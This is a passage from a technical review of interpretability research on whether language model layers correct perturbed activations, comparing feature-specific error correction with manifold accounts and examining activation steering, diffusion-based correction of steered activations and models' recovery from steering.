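Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions toward random ones, and the median exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They conclude that p is higher when a direction matches a feature more closely. If so, the exponents measured with contrastive directions are lower than those for the model's real features, which these directions only approximate.

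They also caution that a direction with a high exponent is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, their search for directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Their response model suggests one reason. Suppose two directions are equal combinations of three features each, with no feature in common. Mixing the two directions scales all the features in each group together, so the pair has the same exponent as two single features. The exponent can therefore show that two directions are made up of separate sets of features, but not that either is a single feature.

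### A toy network with known features

Because nobody knows a language model's true features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested their method on a small network designed by Dmitry Vaintrob. Its input has two features set to 1 and the rest set to 0, with random noise added to every value. The network has to recover the clean input, using 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Its connections are random, and the researchers tuned only their sparsity and two scaling factors.

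Along the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and the network with the most features per neuron had the highest. It fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true directions, the exponent was between 2.3 and 2.6. The language model results could therefore come from features with an exponent of 3 or more, measured along imperfect directions.

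This result shows that the method can detect correction based on feature directions, but it is a poor guide to the true exponent in language models. The network's neurons apply tanh³, which shrinks small inputs almost to zero. An input of 1 gives 0.44, while 0.1 gives only 0.001. The network therefore has a soft threshold by design, whereas the question for language models is whether training creates one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also put little weight on the specific values.

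The pushes were also very large. A feature that is present has a value of only 1, but in the version with 8,192 features, a push along a single feature crossed the threshold at a length of 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture at 4.70, and a random push at 5.93. The test therefore measures responses far outside the natural range. The noise in the inputs had a typical length of about 16, and random pushes much shorter than this changed the output substantially, which suggests that the network corrects errors only partially.

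### Whether a manifold could produce the same exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't derive an exponent from the manifold account. We can derive one for simple cases, but the results are calculations about idealized networks rather than measurements.

With the ideal denoiser for a flat set, the response depends only on the length of the push's tangential part. In coordinates rescaled so that each pure direction crosses the threshold at 1, the boundary is:

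x² + y² + 2c·xy = 1

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the tangential parts of the two directions. If those parts are perpendicular, c is zero and the exponent is exactly 2. This holds whatever angle the directions make with the manifold, because the rescaling removes differences in sensitivity. The flat denoiser can therefore explain why feature directions are more sensitive than random ones, but not why they are more sensitive than mixtures of feature directions.

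However, the tangential parts of two perpendicular directions need not be perpendicular. If c is about −0.09, an even mixture needs a sine 4.6 per cent larger than a pure direction does, the same as at p = 2.3. A single pair with an exponent of 2.3 is therefore no evidence against this account. But reversing one of the two directions, for example by pushing toward poverty instead of wealth, changes the sign of c. The mixture then needs a sine about 4 per cent smaller than a pure direction does, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8.

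If the signs are arbitrary, positive and negative values of c should be equally common over many pairs, and the median exponent should be close to 2. The contrastive median was 2.30. The mean is less reliable, because negative values of c raise the exponent by more than positive values lower it. If c were −0.09 half the time and 0.09 the other half, the mean would be about 2.04, and larger magnitudes of c would raise it further. This might explain why the controls were slightly above 2.

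For some pairs, though, the signs aren't arbitrary. The 19 directions for natural and programming languages all come from comparing English prompts with either their translations or code, which might give pairs among them a systematic cross-term. Sparse autoencoder directions also have a natural sign. But in about two-thirds of all possible contrastive pairs, at least one direction is for a concept such as wealth or tense, where the sign usually depends on which end the researchers called positive. Remeasuring every pair with one direction reversed would show how much the cross-terms contribute.

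The pushes in these experiments are also large enough that curvature matters, but curvature doesn't obviously help the manifold account. In the torus from earlier, two concepts each have their own circle. If both circles have radius R and later layers return every activation to the nearest point on the torus, a straight push of length R along one circle moves the activation by 45 degrees. Pushing further has less and less effect, because the angle can't exceed 90 degrees. Splitting the push evenly between the circles avoids some of this loss, so a length of only 0.86R produces the same total displacement. The exponent is then about 1.4, and it approaches 2 from below as the pushes get smaller.

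A set made of several pieces can give exponents above 2. Suppose two thin strands of natural activations cross at the starting point, one along each pure direction. A pure push stays on its strand, but a mixture lands between the two. If later layers moved the mixture all the way to the nearer strand, only its larger part would remain, and the boundary would be a square. Moving it a much shorter distance towards that strand is enough to match the data. If the layers removed 9 per cent of the smaller part, an even mixture would behave as it does at p = 2.3, and removing 23 per cent would give p = 3.

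The boundary in this example has slight corners where a superellipse is smooth. But for p = 2.3, the two curves differ by only about 1 per cent halfway between a pure direction and the even mixture. The median fit error in the experiments was below 2 per cent, so the good fits do not rule out a set made of pieces. Such a set is realistic, since sparse features would produce one.

The two accounts differ only if the strands change direction from place to place, because strands that ran in the same directions everywhere would be feature directions. On the weekday circle, for example, a push in the Tuesday direction has 61 per cent of its squared length along the circle at Monday's point, but only 19 per cent at Friday's. A model that returned activations to the circle would therefore preserve much more of the push at Monday's point than at Friday's, whereas a model that protects the Tuesday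 direction itself should respond to the push at both points.

The existing results somewhat favour fixed directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed each contrastive direction once, from its own set of prompts, and applied it to activations from unrelated text. But they took the median response over 30 activations before fitting the exponent, so a direction could have been special at some activations and not at others. Their default layer is also very early, where an activation may represent little beyond the current word. Fitting exponents to individual activations in middle layers would be a stricter test.

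The table compares the predictions of feature-specific correction with those of the two versions of the manifold account. The predictions for a return to a smooth manifold assume that the natural set is thin.

| Perturbation | Feature-specific correction | Return to one smooth manifold | Return to several pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Suppressed until some feature crosses its threshold | Almost entirely removed | Almost entirely removed, but a long push may end on another piece |
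| Tangential | Survives if it is concentrated on a few features | Survives almost in full | Survives while it stays on a piece |
| Along one absent feature | Survives once it crosses the threshold | Only the tangential part survives | Survives where a piece runs in that direction |
| Even mixture of two features | Needs a longer push than either alone (p above 2) | Needs about the same push (p near 2), or a shorter one on a torus | Needs a longer push if the mixture leaves the pieces (p above 2) |
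| The same direction at a distant activation | Has a similar effect | Effect changes with the manifold's local directions | Effect changes from piece to piece |

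## Steering along and away from the manifold

Steering moves activations much further than most of the noise experiments did, and in a chosen direction, so it shows whether later layers can still restore an activation after a large change.

### Why adding a vector can leave the natural set

The usual method, additive steering, adds a fixed vector v to an activation a at some layer:

a′ = a + m · v

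The strength m sets the size of the change. Researchers often use a contrastive direction for v, which is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without some behaviour. Since v connects two averages of natural activations, part of it probably runs along the natural set. But a long straight step generally leaves a curved set, and steering adds the same v even where the set runs in other directions.

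Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the steering vector v often needs to be about as long as the activation, or longer. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length makes the activation 41 per cent longer and turns it by 45 degrees, which is slightly past the end of the plateau in GPT-2 small.

Additive steering is also unreliable. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) notes that its effect varies between inputs and that high strengths can degrade the text. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions, Braun found that steering worked more reliably when the individual activation differences used to compute v pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

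This gives a test of the conjecture. If later layers fully restored displaced activations, keeping a steered activation on the natural set would bring no gain, because those layers would return it to the set anyway. A gain is therefore evidence that restoration is incomplete. Finding no gain would be weaker evidence that restoration is complete, since later layers might not respond to the part of the change that leaves the set.

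### Following a curve or cutting across it

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares the two kinds of path directly in Llama 3.1 8B. For the days of the week, the experiment has three steps:

1. Reduce the last-token activations at layer 28 from 49 prompts, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", to 64 principal components, and fit a smooth closed curve through the averages for the seven answers.
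2. For each pair of days, take 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the two averages.
3. Insert each point into runs on 16 prompts, and record the probability of each day and of all other tokens together.

The curved path from Monday to Thursday moved probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Straight paths tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated tokens became more probable than any of the possible answers near the middle of the straight path.

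To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities for each answer. They added up the outputs' distances from this curve at all 50 points. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …), which is zero when p and q are identical.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line | Ratio |
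|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The ratios are similar, but the absolute distances differ greatly. For weekdays, the straight line's average distance per point is about 0.019, which is the distance between giving an answer a probability of 100 per cent and giving it 96 per cent. For ages it is 0.27, which corresponds to a drop from 100 to 58 per cent. The weekday average includes paths between neighbouring days, where the straight line hardly leaves the curve, so it may understate the error on longer paths.

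The jumps are weaker evidence against restoration than they seem. On a perfect circle, the middle 29 per cent of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is closest to Wednesday or Thursday, so a model that returned each point to the nearest weekday would go through all four days in order. But each day's average could also have its own component, perpendicular to the plane of the circle and to the other days' components. If these components are longer than about 0.55 times the radius, every point on the line is closer to Tuesday or Friday than to any other day. Returning each point to the nearest natural activation would then produce a jump. Full restoration can't explain the unnatural outputs, though, since every restored activation should give a natural output.

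The setup of the comparison favors the curve in some ways. The curve passes through the seven averages, and the output curve used to judge it passes through the ordinary outputs for the same seven answers. The curved path also changed only the 64 components, while the straight path replaced the whole activation. This difference should matter little for weekdays, because activations from 49 prompts can differ in at most 48 directions, so the 64 components contain all the differences between them. It could matter more for the ages task, which has 909 prompts, but that task has the lowest ratio of the four.

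A more serious limitation is the choice of layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an activation inserted at layer 28 passes through only a few more. Plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter with every layer after the patch, and if Llama also restores activations gradually, little restoration would happen in so few layers. The result rules out complete restoration in the last few layers, but it doesn't rule out restoration over half the network.

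The researchers also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search moved toward the curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the resulting path, compared with 42 per cent for the straight line. For ages, it accounted for only 47 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the line. In the months, letters and ages tasks, the researchers also had to penalize unusual lengths to keep the search from moving toward very long activations that could also produce the outputs, which suggests that activations may not have to be natural to produce natural outputs.

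The same approach works on surfaces. Given random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, the model produced activations that formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row or column and left the other nearly fixed. In all these tasks, however, each answer corresponds to a position on the manifold. The researchers leave for later work behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, for which nobody has mapped a comparable manifold.

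### Correcting steered activations with a diffusion model

Luo and colleagues avoid the need for a map of each concept. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from web text. Each activation comes from a middle layer of a Llama model, such as layer 15 of the version with 8 billion parameters. During training, they mix a natural activation z₀ with random noise ε:

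z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

The network receives the mixture z_t and the noise level t, and learns to predict u = ε − z₀. Since z_t = z₀ + t · u, subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture gives an estimate of the clean activation. The network is a denoiser like the one in the theory of autoencoders, but it works at every noise level. It can also generate new activations by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

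Luo and colleagues correct a steered activation by mixing it half and half with noise and denoising it in about 20 steps. The noise hides the fine details, and the denoising network fills them in with details typical of natural activations. More noise allows a stronger correction but preserves less of the intended change.

The evidence that the network has learned the natural distribution is mixed. Its generated activations overlapped with real ones in the two main directions of variation, and were closer to them by the Fréchet distance than a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were. But this distance depends only on means and covariances, so the Gaussian activations that Finlayson and colleagues could easily tell from natural ones would also do well on it. Better evidence is that the correction does little damage to natural activations. Adding noise to them and then denoising them raised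 the language model's prediction error by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder.

The researchers then tested the correction on three kinds of steering. With 500 random sparse autoencoder directions in the 8-billion-parameter model, it improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the intended concept, both judged by another language model. It did the same for three personality traits in the instruction-tuned version. For one of these traits, evil, steering at strength 3 with the correction was as fluent as steering at strength 2 without it. The third test steered a smaller Llama model toward positive sentiment, and diffusion models trained with more compute gave better results.

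Luo and colleagues found that, at equal fluency, the concept was stronger with the correction than without it, so the correction doesn't make the text more fluent only by weakening the steering. The roughly 16 layers after the steered one therefore don't do everything the diffusion model does. This is better evidence against full restoration than the weekday experiment, because many more layers could have restored the activation.

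The gain does not show that the natural set has few dimensions, because a diffusion model can learn any distribution. The gain also may not depend on curvature. A linear denoiser like the one in the flat example, which needs only the mean and covariance of natural activations, might produce some of it. Comparing the two denoisers would show how much of the gain comes from structure not captured by the mean and covariance.

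### A decay curve that assumes a manifold

*Why Steering Works* offers a formula for the trade-off between a concept's strength and the quality of the text. Besides a manifold near which activations lie, it assumes that later layers can use an activation less well the further it is from that manifold. For positive strengths, it writes this "validity" as:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is a strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, and L and p set how quickly validity decreases as the strength moves away from m₊. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The log-odds that the model prefers an answer with the concept to one without it are (αm + β) · D(m) + b. The log-odds that it gives a usable answer have the same form without the αm term.

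Suppose m₊ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, α = 1 and β = b = 0. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Increasing the strength beyond 2 weakens the concept and makes the text even worse.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, curves of this kind usually explained over 95 per cent of the variation in both measures. But each curve has eight or nine adjustable constants, and the researchers never measured the distance to a manifold. They list the manifold among their assumptions, and the fit does not confirm it.

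The same formula also follows from normalization, without any manifold. Suppose v is perpendicular to a, and a later layer rescales a + m · v to its original length before reading it. The rescaling multiplies everything in the activation by:

(1 + m²‖v‖² / ‖a‖²)^(−1/2)

This is D(m) with m₊ = 0, L = ‖a‖²/‖v‖² and p = 1/2. A linear readout of the rescaled activation then gives the preference formula exactly, and a readout perpendicular to v gives the formula for usable answers. Since most transformer blocks rescale their input, a good fit can't show that leaving a manifold causes the decline.

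### Choosing a strength that lands in a basin

Finlayson and colleagues used the low-speed regions around natural activations to choose a steering strength for each token. Their steering vector was the difference between the average layer-16 activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia in Llama 3.1 8B. They rotated each activation toward Chinese and measured the speed, which is how far layers 16 to 19 moved neighbouring points apart. The speed usually fell to a second minimum, and the model produced Chinese tokens near it. The researchers set the strength so that the activation landed at the deepest minimum in that direction, and didn't steer if the only other minimum lay in the opposite direction.

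They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 English Wikipedia activations. The table shows the share of top predictions in each script on two sets of 10,000 new tokens. The remaining predictions are tokens that fit either language, such as punctuation.

| Choice of strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
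| Fixed, untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Landing in the basin | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Best for each token | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

On Wikipedia, landing in the basin closed about 9 per cent of the gap between tuned steering and the best possible strength, compared with about 37 per cent on other text, as measured by non-Chinese output. The basins therefore contain useful information about where to steer, and it carries over to new kinds of text better than a tuned constant does.

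It is less clear that the basins attract activations. If they pulled in every activation that crossed their boundary, the exact landing point would hardly matter, so any steering strength within the right range would work. The method may help because a fixed strength leaves some activations short of the boundary and carries others past the basin. Or the speed minimum may be where the output is least sensitive to small errors. Neither explanation requires a layer to move the activation toward the minimum.

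### Recovery over later tokens

A model generates each token with one forward pass, a run through all its layers. Each new pass can use the tokens already generated. A steered model can therefore recover by detecting problems in its earlier text, even if no layer has corrected a displaced activation.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery of this kind. They asked five models 38 "explain how" questions and steered them toward an unrelated concept at every generated token. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and started again with a much better answer. Of its steered responses, 7.4 per cent contained a restart like this, and 3.8 per cent both restarted and improved. For each of the four smaller models, fewer than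 1 per cent of responses did both. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering.

Reading off-topic text is enough to make Llama 3.3 70B restart its response, even without displaced activations to detect. When the researchers removed the steering and presented the start of an off-topic response as the model's own, the model restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, and about 95 per cent of these attempts succeeded. In the matching steered runs, it restarted only 2 to 3 per cent of the time, and about half of these attempts succeeded. Steering thus made recovery harder. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate under steering from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent.

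The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the steered model's text, using 447 episodes of recovery. The text scored 8.7 on average when the model had no earlier text to continue from, and 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage of the same length as the text after the restart. The model's own text after restarting scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

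The other half might come from an internal mechanism that resists steering, or from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text. Selection may also contribute, because a response counts as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, while the continuations of the inserted passages were not selected for success. None of these explanations requires the layers to return an activation to the natural set within a single pass. A long, coherent response under steering is therefore poor evidence for the conjecture, and experiments on the next token alone are more informative.

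### Limited restoration or a different natural region

Two versions of the conjecture are compatible with the steering results. One is that the layers restore only small displacements, which fits the plateaus and the loss of fluency under strong steering. It also fits Luo and colleagues' finding that their correction helped sentiment steering most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. But the correction would also help most under strong steering if the layers restored nothing, because the uncorrected error grows with steering strength.

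In the other version, the layers move a displaced activation to a different part of the natural set. The model would then write coherent text with a changed meaning, as it does when steering succeeds. Finlayson and colleagues describe a suggestive example. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response, moving its activation into the basin where refusals normally lie. The model refused to answer, and the activations of its later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering. However, those tokens followed the beginning of a refusal, so the text alone could have kept their activations there.

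Feature-specific error correction also allows a push along a feature direction to persist, so steering would change the text's meaning without making it incoherent. It can also explain roughly how strong steering can be before the text deteriorates. A push along one feature affects the readings of the others much as a random push does, and in the idealized network with 20,000 features, a random push crossed a threshold at a length of about 5. An activation with 20 features present has a length of about 4.5. Steering would therefore begin to switch on unrelated features when the vector is about as long as the activation, which is the range where Luo and colleagues found their correction most useful.
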